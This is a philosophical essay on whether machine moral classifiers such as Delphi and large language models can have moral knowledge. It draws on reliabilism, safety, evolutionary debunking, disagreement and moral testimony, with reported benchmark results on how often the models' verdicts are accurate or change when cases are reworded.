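Ernest Sosa's distinction between two grades of knowledge partly accommodates the objection that premise 1 is too generous. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and *apt* if it hits the target because of the skill. A skilful shot that one gust blows off course and a second gust blows back is accurate and adroit but not apt. Likewise, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence.

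*Animal knowledge* is apt belief, which both animals and people have. *Reflective knowledge* also requires the subject to have an apt view of the belief's aptness, so that she understands that her source is trustworthy. The imaginary chicken-sexer has animal knowledge, while the real one also has at least some reflective knowledge because he knows that his teachers checked his work.

The verdict classifier could at best have animal moral knowledge, because it has no view about itself. A reasoning model might have a little more. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Llama's confidence in its answers to the ETHICS cases differed from its accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average. A system whose confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong has some information about its own reliability, though this is far from understanding why the source of its judgements is reliable.

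Some theories that appeal to intellectual virtue are stricter. Fierro and colleagues adapt a definition from Linda Zagzebski on which a model knows something only if it came to believe it out of a concern for truth alone. A model trained to please raters would have trouble meeting that condition, and many people would too.

### Norman and Truetemp

In *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge*, Laurence BonJour (1980) attacked premise 1 with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thought Norman was irrational to believe this, because from Norman's own point of view the belief is no different from a hunch. The case is meant to show that reliability isn't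 enough for justification, and so isn't enough for knowledge.

In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), Keith Lehrer imagines a surgeon who implants a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it, such as that it is 104 degrees. He accepts these thoughts without ever checking a thermometer, and is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much. Lehrer argued that Truetemp lacks knowledge because he doesn't know that his information is correct.

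Both cases seem to fit a moral classifier uncomfortably well. Its developers may have test results showing that it is reliable, but the classifier has no such evidence.

In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman replied that Norman's case is hard to imagine as BonJour describes it. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would have noticed that his odd beliefs kept turning out true. Since he hasn't noticed this, he ought to conclude that he has no such power and drop the belief. He therefore has evidence against his belief, so it isn't knowledge under premise 1. This argument excludes a thinker who could have reflected and didn't, but not a classifier, which can't reflect. By Goldman's reasoning, then, a simple system might have knowledge that a negligent person in the same position would lack. That sounds strange, but people say something similar about small children, who know that the dog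 is in the garden without ever having asked whether their eyesight is reliable.

Other reliabilists say that the ability must properly belong to the subject. John Greco requires it to be integrated with the rest of the subject's thinking, so that the subject's other beliefs could correct it. Truetemp's device is not integrated in this way, and the credit for his accuracy goes to the surgeon. The implication for a classifier is unclear. A classifier has no other beliefs with which its verdicts could be integrated, so it might fail the requirement completely. However, Truetemp existed before the device and could disown it, whereas there is no classifier apart from the trained network.

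Sosa's distinction allows a third reply, that both men have animal knowledge and we hesitate to credit them with knowledge because they lack the reflective kind. Someone who is sure that Norman has neither kind won't accept this, but it is unclear how much weight such certainty deserves. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg (2008), in *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions*, found that people were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature just after reading about a clear case of knowledge, and more willing just after reading about a clear case of ignorance.

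The two cases make it hard to maintain that a system without reasons could have everything a thoughtful person has when she knows that an act is wrong. They are less effective against the claim that it could have more basic knowledge.

### Which process, and how easily wrong?

Someone who looks at a stopped clock at the one minute when it happens to be right gets a true belief from a usually reliable process, and still doesn't know the time. Philosophers therefore often add *safety*: a belief is safe if, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. Had she looked a minute later, she would have been wrong. (Many moral truths, if they are true at all, could not have been false, so for them one has to ask whether the same method could easily have given a false verdict on a similar question.)

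Both reliability and safety depend on what counts as the same process. According to PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism*, the process behind a person's belief that she is looking at a computer belongs to several types at once, including visual perception, visual perception in favourable conditions, and visual perception in favourable conditions at that place and time. These types can differ in reliability. The narrowest has a single instance, so it is perfectly reliable whenever the belief is true, and using it would make every true belief knowledge. The *generality problem* is to say which type counts, and why. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, raise it as an objection to reliabilism as a whole, arguing that the theory has no definite implications until someone identifies the relevant processes.

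An example shows how much this matters for machines. Suppose that a verdict classifier judges 95 of 100 ordinary moral cases correctly and, for the sake of argument, that its outputs count as beliefs. Someone then rewords every case without changing anything morally important, and the classifier gets only 70 right.

If the relevant process is "judging cases in ordinary wording", it is 95 per cent reliable. If it is "judging cases in whatever wording they arrive", its reliability depends on the proportion *w* that arrive in the unusual wording:

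reliability = 0.95(1 − *w*) + 0.70*w* = 0.95 − 0.25*w*.

If knowledge required a process that is right at least 90 per cent of the time, the classifier would qualify as long as no more than a fifth of the cases were of the second sort. So it might have moral knowledge when its developers type in the cases but not when the public does, even though the network is the same.

Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, proposes a solution that ought to suit machines, since it identifies the process by the exact procedure that turns inputs into outputs, along with any psychological variables that affect how the procedure runs. With a neural network, one can write that procedure down. But the classifier runs the same procedure on both wordings, so Lyons's proposal seems to favour the broad type unless wording counts as one of the variables. One still has to specify which mixture of inputs to average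 over.

Safety concerns single verdicts. Of the 95 correct verdicts, between 65 and 70 stay correct after the rewording, and the other 25 to 30 become wrong. Those 25 to 30 were not safe, at least if people might easily have used the other wording. The verdicts that stay correct aren't all safe either. A verdict that would fail on one rewording in ten has a 90 per cent chance of passing a single test, and still has a 12 per cent chance of passing twenty.

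The classifier may have knowledge in the easy cases. Its verdict that Anna may stop for the cyclist is safe if it holds up under every rewording that anyone is likely to use, however badly the classifier does elsewhere. People, too, know the answers to easy sums while getting hard ones wrong. But the easy cases must be defined by something other than the classifier's success, or we are back to using the narrowest type. They might be cases of serious physical injury, or cases on which the network is highly confident. A stricter reliabilist would also look at the whole record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge combined reliability in situations close to the actual one with reliability across the range of a process's uses. The classifier's 70 per cent may be too low for the second.

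### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi, a system much like the verdict classifier, online. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe how they built it. A user typed in a situation, and Delphi returned a short verdict such as "it's rude" without giving reasons. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

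Delphi started as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Its developers trained it first on common-sense questions and then on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. The judgements came mostly from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. People made fewer than 1.7 million judgements themselves, because the team produced many of the items by negating or recombining others.

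Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8 per cent of examples it had not seen. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, matched them on 60.2 per cent, or 82.8 per cent with examples in the prompt. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a test with 259 situations that add context to a simple act. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, though the size of the shift agreed only 74.5 per cent of the time. A table of stored answers could not do this for situations that nobody had listed.

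Delphi's failures were just as striking. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi found it reasonable to spend $15 on one's children's Christmas presents, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors to the website soon got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts and to approve of genocide, and the institute added disclaimers within days. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that the developers said Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. Delphi also called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

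Even the 92.8 per cent figure measures agreement with labels, while a reliabilist needs to know how often the verdicts were true. If 95 per cent of the labels were true and every question had two possible answers, Delphi's accuracy could be anywhere from 87.8 per cent, if it reproduced every mistaken label, to 97.8 per cent, if it reproduced none. Since Delphi learned from the same kind of labels, it would tend to reproduce any mistakes that most of the crowdworkers shared. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires and found that its answers broadly matched the values of the kind of people who had labelled its data.

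The average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox can be very accurate, but in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) deny that morality is a question of that kind. Majorities in parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma, and a model trained on the majority's judgements could inherit that prejudice. Averaging also leaves out the debate and dissent through which societies have come to reject practices such as slavery. Delphi's developers present it as describing what people think, but it gives users judgements about what is right or wrong.

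Talat and colleagues sometimes write as if moral questions had no correct answers for an average to approach. That would threaten human moral knowledge too, and it is hard to reconcile with their own conviction that discrimination against Roma is wrong whatever the majority thinks. The Roma example better supports the reliabilist objection that the process that produced the labels is unreliable on the very questions on which a community is prejudiced. Jiang and colleagues model their method on a procedure that John Rawls proposed in 1951, but Rawls wanted the judgements of competent people, made calmly and without a personal stake. Those restrictions were meant to exclude common sources of error, and crowdsourcing mostly drops them.

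Talat and colleagues also argue that nobody can hold Delphi to account, and they call such systems "unsafe at any accuracy". This may be a good reason not to let a machine make moral decisions, but it doesn't show that the machine's verdicts aren't knowledge, because a reliable witness who refuses to answer questions may still know what happened.

The 2025 article describes two attempts to correct Delphi's errors. For the first, Delphi+, the developers trained the model further on 78,131 questions from the public, with corrected answers. They tested it on 8,094 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as that poor people have the right to own property. The original denied 1.3 per cent of these and Delphi+ denied 0.7 per cent. With "should have" in place of "have", the figures were 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, so some of the errors may have been descriptions of an unjust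 world. The second version breaks a case into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases, adds rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. It corrects the verdict on mass genocide for the greater good. This method, which is closer to reasoning, raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent on deliberately difficult cases, where Delphi had been worst, but lowered it by 2.0 per cent on ordinary ones. By 2025 general-purpose models had narrowed the gap without a dedicated moral training set. GPT-4 matched 79.5 per cent of the Norm Bank judgements with no examples in the prompt.

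### Verdicts that change with the wording

The harmless rewordings in the invented example have a real precedent in *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, 2022). The paper studied GPT-3 rather than Delphi, but its short scenarios came from ETHICS, which was also one of Delphi's training sources. Given a prompt filled with labelled examples that shared words with the scenario it had to judge, GPT-3 reached 94.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for human workers.

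They then reworded scenarios by hand until the model got them wrong, and published 30 rewordings that caused errors. Ten people judged each version and rated how much the rewording had changed the morally relevant details, from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

| Original | Reworded | People who agreed with the official label, before and after | Median rating of the moral change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I poured the hot coffee into the cup. | The same sentence, with "dumped" for "poured" and "burning hot" for "hot" | 100%, 100% | 1 |
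| I fed the stray cat some beer from my lunch bag. | I fed the stray cat my previously unopened lunchtime beer. | 100%, 100% | 1 |
| I set an alarm clock so I would wake up on time. | I rigged my alarm clock to emit an explosive noise at an appropriate time. | 100%, 70% | 3 |
| I adopted a cat from the animal shelter. | I wanted the cat, so I took it from the animal shelter. | 90%, 20% | 3 |

The coffee and beer examples count against GPT-3. If "dumped" and "burning" are enough to make GPT-3 judge pouring coffee wrong, its original verdict was correct but not safe. In the second cat example, however, most people also changed their minds, presumably because the new sentence suggests theft, so the model was responding to a difference in meaning. The median rating was 1 or 2 in 23 of the 30 pairs, so most of the rewordings were fairly harmless, but some were not.

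Albrecht and colleagues were looking for failures, so the 30 pairs don't measure how often GPT-3 would fail in ordinary use. Similar wordings might fool people too, but nobody searched as hard for them. But the model's ordinary mistakes were also odd. In 59 per cent of them, none of the human workers had disagreed with the official label. The workers' mistakes came most often from reading different assumptions into the scenario.

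These results come from a model that is now several generations old. In *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues gave the reworded scenarios to GPT-4, which got most of them right. It still missed that moving a pen an inch to the right of the bridge of someone's nose puts it in their eye, but that is an error about anatomy more than about morals. The low rate of flips in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* suggests that newer models are also more reliable. If so, the reliabilist case for machine moral knowledge is considerably stronger than it was in 2022.

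### Whose knowledge is in the table?

If its author was careful, the answer table is right about every case it lists, whereas Delphi gets some cases wrong. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that the table knows it would be wrong for Anna to walk on. A reliabilist can agree that it doesn't know this, most simply because it has no beliefs.

Goldman's idea of conditional reliability gives a second explanation. Looking up a verdict gives a true answer only if the stored verdict is true, and the table contains true verdicts because its author judged well. In Sosa's terms, a correct answer manifests the author's competence, not the table's. Delphi also depends on other people's judgement, but it returns verdicts on cases that nobody labelled, so its own processing must contribute something to its success.

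A new case or a new wording easily defeats the table, but only because the table is small. A larger one could have a line for every possible description of twenty words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it would need 10^80 lines, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used an imaginary machine of this kind to argue that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. If an infallible author had filled in all the lines, the table would be right in every wording, and its answers would be reliable and safe however one chose to describe the process. It would still seem to be a record of what its author knew. A reliabilist can agree, but only by requiring that the table have beliefs or that its success be attributable to the table itself, and neither requirement is about reliability.

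## Why moral truths may be harder to know reliably

Someone can accept reliabilism about eyesight and still doubt that anyone is reliable about right and wrong. This doubt has four main grounds: we can check moral judgements only against other moral judgements; basic moral truths, if there are any, could not have been false; the forces that shaped moral judgement did not select for truth; and people disagree about morality. All four apply to careful human reasoners too, so they can't support the negative argument unless reasoning can help overcome them.

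### The missing check

If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them, and we can check by counting the days it rained. We have no such observations for checking a moral judge's confidence. Llama's accuracy on ETHICS, for example, was its rate of agreement with labels that people had supplied, so the 6-point gap between its confidence and its accuracy was measured against those labels.

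Sarah McGrath raised this problem in 2008 about human experts. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, quotes McGrath's complaint that we have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who gets moral questions right. A general version of the argument is:

1. We can tell that a judge is reliable about a subject only by comparing its judgements with the truth, established without relying on judgements of the same kind.
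2. Nobody can establish moral truths without relying on moral judgements.
3. So we can't tell that any moral judge, human or machine, is reliable.

Even if this argument is sound, some judges may still be reliable. McGrath allowed that there might be moral experts whom nobody can identify, and a reliabilist can say that such experts have moral knowledge. In Sosa's terms, the argument casts doubt on reflective moral knowledge but not on animal knowledge.

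Premise 1 also looks too strong. Nobody can test the senses as a whole without using them, yet we don't conclude that we have no idea whether we can see. We compare sight with touch and one look with another. McGrath's own wording is weaker than premise 1, since it allows a moral judgement to serve as a check if hardly anyone disputes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in all cultures agree that one should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning toddler, even if doing so ruins a new suit. A judge who gets that case wrong is unreliable, but getting it right is only some evidence of reliability about similar cases, and very little evidence of reliability about euthanasia.

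Contradictions provide another partial check, because we can tell that one of two conflicting verdicts is false without knowing which. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested a small Google model, Gemma 4, on everyday disputes told from both sides. It sided with the narrator in both tellings about 45 per cent of the time. At least one verdict in each such pair was presumably wrong.

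McGrath's later paper *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) raises a related puzzle for moral realists, who think that moral facts hold independently of what anyone thinks. If there are deep and unobvious moral facts, some people should be better placed than others to discover them, and relying on those people should seem no stranger than relying on a geographer, yet it does. This might be partly because a geographer's clients can go and look for a town, while someone who consults a moral expert on a hard case has no comparable way to check the advice.

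### Truths that could not have been false

If torturing people for fun is wrong, it doesn't just happen to be wrong. This causes trouble for the requirement that knowledge be safe:

1. A true basic moral principle could not have been false.
2. If a claim could not have been false, nobody could easily have believed it falsely.
3. So any belief in a true basic moral principle is safe, however the believer came to hold it.

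Safety was supposed to rule out lucky guesses, but it doesn't rule out any here. *Global Safety* illustrates the problem with arithmetic. Paige works out 12 × 13 on a calculator that, unknown to her, is displaying random numbers, and it happens to show 156. Her belief that 12 × 13 = 156 counts as safe because it could not have been false, but it clearly isn't knowledge.

For a moral version, imagine a program that picks at random from a list of 100 moral principles, 40 true and 60 false, and prints "It is wrong to torture people for fun". Even if we count the output as a safe belief, the program doesn't know that torturing people for fun is wrong. Verdicts on particular cases raise the same problem if the cases are described fully enough. Walking past the cyclist might not have been wrong, because he might have been unhurt. But if it is wrong in one situation, it is wrong in every situation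 with exactly the same features, so if a coin toss lands on "wrong" for the fully described case, that answer is also trivially safe.

The usual repair counts a belief as safe only if the same method could not easily have produced a false belief, on this question or another. The random program fails this test, since 60 of its 100 possible outputs are false. *Global Safety* attributes a version of this repair to Duncan Pritchard and a narrower one to Timothy Williamson, who counts only errors about propositions "close" to the one believed. It objects that Williamson never makes clear what closeness is, and proposes counting the errors that someone could easily have made in the same inquiry. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, doubt that either Pritchard's or Williamson's approach works.

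Suppose the programmer deletes every principle except the one about torture. The program can no longer print a falsehood, yet it seems to know no more than before. *Against global method safety* raises methods with only one possible output as a difficulty for such accounts. The best response is probably to count the deletion as part of the method. If the programmer chose the remaining principle at random, the method could easily have produced a falsehood. If she chose it because she knew it was true, the knowledge is hers rather than the program's, as with the answer table.

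Narrow surroundings can have the same effect as a narrow method. *Global Safety* discusses another case, in which a colour-blind man correctly believes that a frog is green in a region where every frog is bound to be green. A verdict classifier that answers "wrong" to everything would be in the same position if its users only sent it descriptions of violent assaults. Someone would have to send it descriptions of permissible acts to find out whether it could easily have made a mistake.

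These difficulties are compatible with moral knowledge, but a correct principle is weak evidence of it until we know what else the same method would have produced. This also applies to people who reason. Someone who picks a principle at random and deduces a correct verdict from it without error is as lucky as the program.

### Where moral judgements come from

Luck is also the issue in Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Street's argument runs roughly as follows:

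1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on people's evaluative judgements.
2. If realism is true, then either this influence has no relation to the evaluative truths, or selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths.
3. If there is no relation, most of our evaluative judgements are probably off track.
4. Selection did not favour ancestors for grasping evaluative truths.
5. So if realism is true, most of our evaluative judgements are probably off track.

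For premise 1, Street points to judgements found across times and cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, or that we should repay those who treat us well. Creatures inclined to attack their offspring would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull to help those who have groomed them or shared food. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, and thinks that selection worked on such unreflective tendencies long before anyone could make a full moral judgement. She bases premise 4 on what she sees as a better explanation, that these tendencies helped our ancestors survive and reproduce whether or not they matched any moral truths.

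Street finds the conclusion implausible and gives up realism. Someone more attached to realism could give up moral knowledge.

Training raises a parallel worry about language models:

1. Training makes a model more likely to give verdicts that raters approve.
2. Raters can approve a false verdict and reject a true one.
3. So if the model's verdicts are mostly true, that is luck, unless something connects approval with truth.

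Many raters try to judge correctly, and they approve a verdict partly because they think it is true. It is therefore quite plausible that training favours verdicts that competent people think true, whereas the claim that natural selection favoured a grasp of moral truth is poor biology. But whether a model's moral judgements become reliable then depends on whether its raters are reliable, so Street's argument about human beings is relevant again. Training can also add its own distortions, for example if raters prefer answers that agree with them.

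One popular kind of realist reply to Street, the *third-factor* reply, starts from a modest evaluative claim, such as that survival is generally good. Selection led people to value survival, because those who valued it tended to survive. If survival is generally good, their belief is true, even though its truth played no part in producing it. *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* (Korman and Locke 2020) lists more than a dozen philosophers who have defended or advanced such replies. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune 2011) instead argues by cases that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other side if it is false, and that the dilemma therefore poses no new problem for them.

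The obvious objection to third-factor replies is that they assume an evaluative claim to defend our evaluative claims. A cult could defend its beliefs the same way. But we also rely on observation to explain why evolution gave us good eyesight, so rejecting all arguments that are circular in this way would rule out much more than defenses of moral beliefs. Clarke-Doane argues in *Debunking Arguments* that if arguments about origins undermine moral beliefs, they also undermine mathematical ones.

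In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2020) defend a more general principle, which implies that an account of a belief's origin can undermine the belief only by giving us reason to doubt that it is safe or *sensitive* (that we would have given it up had it been false). If basic moral truths could not have been false, and selection would have led us to much the same beliefs anyway, Street's account gives us no reason to doubt that those beliefs are safe or sensitive. Critics answer that the principle is too lenient, because a belief with no explanatory connection to the facts is suspect even if it could not easily have been false.

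This last reply works poorly for machines. Human moral tendencies are old and stable, whereas a model's verdicts depend on its developers' choice of raters and instructions, which could easily have been different. The reply still works for cases where any plausible group of raters would have agreed, probably including Anna's.

A process can also produce abilities it doesn't directly select for. *Tracking the Moral Truth* argues that even if moral truth plays no role in natural selection, individual organisms may have evolved the ability to track it. Pretraining rewards a network only for predicting text, but the network may predict text about arithmetic better if it learns to add. It might likewise predict what thoughtful people write about injuries and promises better if it learns which features of a case matter morally. Whether any model has learned this is an empirical question that the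 training objective doesn't settle.

### Disagreement

People who agree that the death penalty deters nobody can still disagree about whether it is ever justified. This suggests an argument that no system, however well trained, could be reliable about such questions:

1. A judge can be reliable about a question only if the question has a correct answer.
2. On some moral questions, informed and fair-minded people go on disagreeing even when they agree on the other facts.
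3. The best explanation is that these questions have no correct answer.
4. So no judge can be reliable about them.

Premise 3 is the weak point because it requires ruling out every rival explanation of moral disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the parties may disagree about religion or economics without noticing that this is the source of their dispute, that they may be biased, or that the moral facts may be as complex as those in a difficult science. A question can have an answer even if people haven't agreed on it, though the lack of agreement does leave testers without an answer key.

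McGrath's argument from disagreement does not rely on premise 3. McGrath argued that even if there is a correct answer and I happen to have it, I don't know it if others reject my answer and I have no more reason to suspect error in them than in myself. She argued that everyone is in this position on hotly contested moral questions.

Sherman shows that this would demand a lot if it meant giving everyone's opinion equal weight. In a 2014 American poll, large majorities thought human cloning was wrong, so Sherman, who tentatively saw nothing inherently wrong with it, would have had to become confident that it was. Delphi more or less adopts the majority view in this way, because it was trained to match the crowd. If the opinions of people in the past also count, slavery might have to be judged acceptable, since most people in history may have thought it was.

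King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, objects that McGrath's key premise lacks adequate support and is probably false. In reply, McGrath accepts that the abolitionists had good reason to think they were better judges than their opponents, because money from the slave trade had skewed their opponents' judgement. Sherman points out that no independent check shows that money distorts *moral* views, but that it distorts so many other views that the inference is reasonable. McGrath's concession also makes the lack of an independent check less of a problem, because we can detect bias, bad arguments and false beliefs about race without first settling whether slavery is wrong.

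### Williamson's reply

In *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, Williamson (2022) argues that if there are moral truths, there is no special obstacle to knowing them, and that we do know some, such as that slavery is wrong. A sceptic may object that upbringing is an unreliable source, since anyone raised in a slave-holding society would probably have thought slavery acceptable. But anyone raised among people certain that the earth is flat would probably have believed that too, and we still know that it is round. Errors prevent us from knowing something only if they occur in situations close to our own, and the flat-earth upbringing is too remote.

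The sceptic is likely to say that we have real experts on the shape of the earth, while the flat-earthers have impostors. Williamson accepts this, but notes that anyone who argues this way is using what we know to dismiss the possibility that we are wrong. A realist can likewise use our knowledge that slavery is wrong to dismiss the possibility of error, unless the sceptic has already assumed that we don't know this.

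Williamson also argues that moral knowledge needs only *local* reliability. Suppose one society condemns a gesture everywhere and another approves of it everywhere. At least one of them is wrong about the gesture in the other society, but each may be right about it at home, where it understands what the gesture means. Each may therefore have plenty of moral knowledge. By the same reasoning, a model trained mostly on American judgements might know a good deal about American manners while making mistakes about eating with the left hand in India.

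Williamson's account explains how people know such things without theory. Someone who reads that Alex was poisoned judges at once that the poisoning was wrong, much as she might judge that it was premeditated. Many philosophers would reconstruct this as a deduction from two premises, that the poisoning had certain non-moral features and that whatever has those features is wrong. Williamson replies that people are usually surer of the verdict than of any such principle. A principle that condemns all poisonings, for example, condemns poisoning Hitler in 1939. And to check the principle, one has to imagine an act with those features and judge whether it is wrong, which takes the ability that the deduction was supposed to replace. If every verdict needed an earlier verdict, nobody could ever start, so at least some verdicts come from a capacity to recognise wrongness in particular cases, as we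 recognise faces or rudeness. People can later use this capacity to formulate principles, and then use the principles to correct it.

If this is right, moral knowledge doesn't always come from inference, which helps the minimal and responsiveness views. It helps the verdict classifier less than it might seem to, because Williamson's judge responds to evidence and can mention circumstances that support her verdict, even though she didn't reason from them step by step. The classifier can't do this, and it might be recognising words that tend to go with blame.

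The reply also works only if there are moral truths, and it is much more convincing about slavery than about abortion. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts that we have moral knowledge in Williamson's sense but doubts that it gives people what they want from it. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth, whose "ought" stands for a different property, might know as much about their property as we know about ours. If we ought to kill one person to save five, but in their sense of the word we ought not to, both communities could know all this and still face the question of what to do. Similarly, two models trained in different communities might both have moral knowledge but give opposite advice.

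### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning doesn't remove any of the four problems. Moral reasoners start from moral judgements that they can't check against anything wholly non-moral, and natural selection or training may have skewed those judgements. Philosophers have long argued about the hard cases without converging. Still, reasoning might make people more reliable. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, discusses the claim that training in philosophy makes moral intuitions more trustworthy. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

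De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried to improve Gemma 4's moral judgement by rewarding good arguments. They used 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory and compared them in pairs, and training rewarded the winners.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
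| Sides with the narrator in both tellings of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent in one respect but not more accurate. This doesn't show that good moral reasoning is useless, because the model was judging its own arguments and may have learned to sound decisive by rewarding the wrong things in them.

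Reasoning does more to correct particular errors. Some people have reasoned their way to the belief that a stranger's child matters as much as their own, which natural selection would hardly have favoured. Abolitionists needed reasoning to work out that their opponents had a financial motive and false beliefs about race. This helped them see why they could trust their own judgement over that of so many others, and gave them a better claim to reflective knowledge. But someone who simply recognised that slavery was wrong may still have known it, even if they could not have answered its defenders.

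## Moral knowledge from testimony

Most people alive today came to believe that slavery is wrong because the people they grew up among told them so, not because they reasoned their way to it. If their belief counts as moral knowledge, a person can know that something is wrong without having worked out why, and it is harder to insist that a machine must work it out. Moral testimony is therefore the main human test of the argument that artificial systems cannot have moral knowledge without moral reasoning.

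### Borrowing a moral judgement

Karen Jones (1999) described such a case in *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge*. Peter has lived for two years in a cooperative house where every member must approve each newcomer. The women in the house turn down several men as sexist. Peter opposes sexism and recognises blatant cases, but he often misses subtler ones, even when the women point to their evidence. He won't take their word for it, so he thinks the rejections are unjust, and he moves out. Jones thinks that Peter should have believed the women, and that he would have gained moral knowledge from them by doing so.

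Reviewing the article, Wiland (1999) objected that Peter needs to learn only a non-moral fact from the women. If they tell him that an applicant treated men and women differently, he can infer that the treatment was probably unjustified, because he already believes that such treatment usually is. Jones replied that almost all our norms of interaction vary with gender, so a principle against treating the sexes differently can't support this inference. If that is right, what Peter lacks is the women's ability to tell which differences are objectionable.

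*Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* (Harman 2019) gives an example that mostly avoids this dispute. Kevin is deciding whether to fail a student who has had trouble at home and hasn't handed in the main paper for the course. He emails the details to Lois, a more experienced colleague, who is in a hurry and replies only that it would be wrong to fail the student. Lois got the facts of the case from Kevin, so he learns the moral verdict from her rather than the facts. Her verdict may still depend on facts he lacks, since she may know more than he does about what failing does to students. Harman thinks that Kevin can come to know the verdict this way, and that people sometimes do gain moral knowledge like this.

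### Google Morals

Sarah McGrath calls moral deference *pure* when the hearer has the same non-moral information as the speaker and adopts the speaker's moral view because he thinks the speaker is the better judge. A student who accepts a history lecturer's view of which Nazi was the worst is not deferring purely, because he relies on the lecturer's knowledge of what each of them did.

In an interview on Pierson and Gibert's podcast (the episode *Sarah McGrath*), McGrath contrasts two husbands. One feels sure that he should turn right, but defers to his wife, who has a better sense of direction, and turns left. The other has looked at the facts about factory farming and thinks that eating meat is fine, but believes his wife when she tells him it is immoral. When people ask why he is a vegetarian, he says that his wife told him eating meat was wrong. Deferring to his wife seems sensible in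 the driver's case but odd in the vegetarian's.

McGrath holds that people can get knowledge from moral deference just as they can from deference about physics, and she doesn't rule out that the vegetarian can have knowledge. According to Sliwa, McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) explains the oddness of moral deference by the difficulty of identifying moral experts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives a different explanation: it is suspicious to defer to someone no better placed than oneself, and most people are about equally well placed in moral matters.

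Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, removes both difficulties by imagining an app that reliably answers any moral question. Its user, Gary, wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his moral intuitions. He has no patience for moral theory, and he fears that studying it would make him sophisticated, convincing and wrong. So he looks up every moral question on Google Morals and follows the answers. Howell thinks something is still wrong with Gary, even though his source is reliable.

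Howell also points out that deferring to one's own past moral views can seem odd. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should believe it again. If he has also forgotten his moral views and learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, readopting that belief immediately seems problematic. Yet he has no particular reason to suspect his former self of lying or of being a worse judge than he is now.

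### No knowledge, or knowledge with a flaw

Gary's habit might be objectionable because it gives him no moral knowledge, or because it gives him knowledge without something else that matters. Only the first objection would support the negative argument, and Howell notes that few people defend that objection.

*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) considers two arguments that moral knowledge cannot be gained from testimony, and finds neither convincing. The first is that moral knowledge is a skill, like swimming, which nobody can acquire just by being told. Some moral knowledge is a skill, since knowing how to be kind without being patronising takes practice, but knowing *that* one should be kind is not. The second argument is that knowing a moral claim requires understanding it, which in turn requires access to the reasons it is true. This conflates understanding what a claim means with understanding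 why it is true. Someone can understand the statement that a remark was unkind without knowing what made it unkind.

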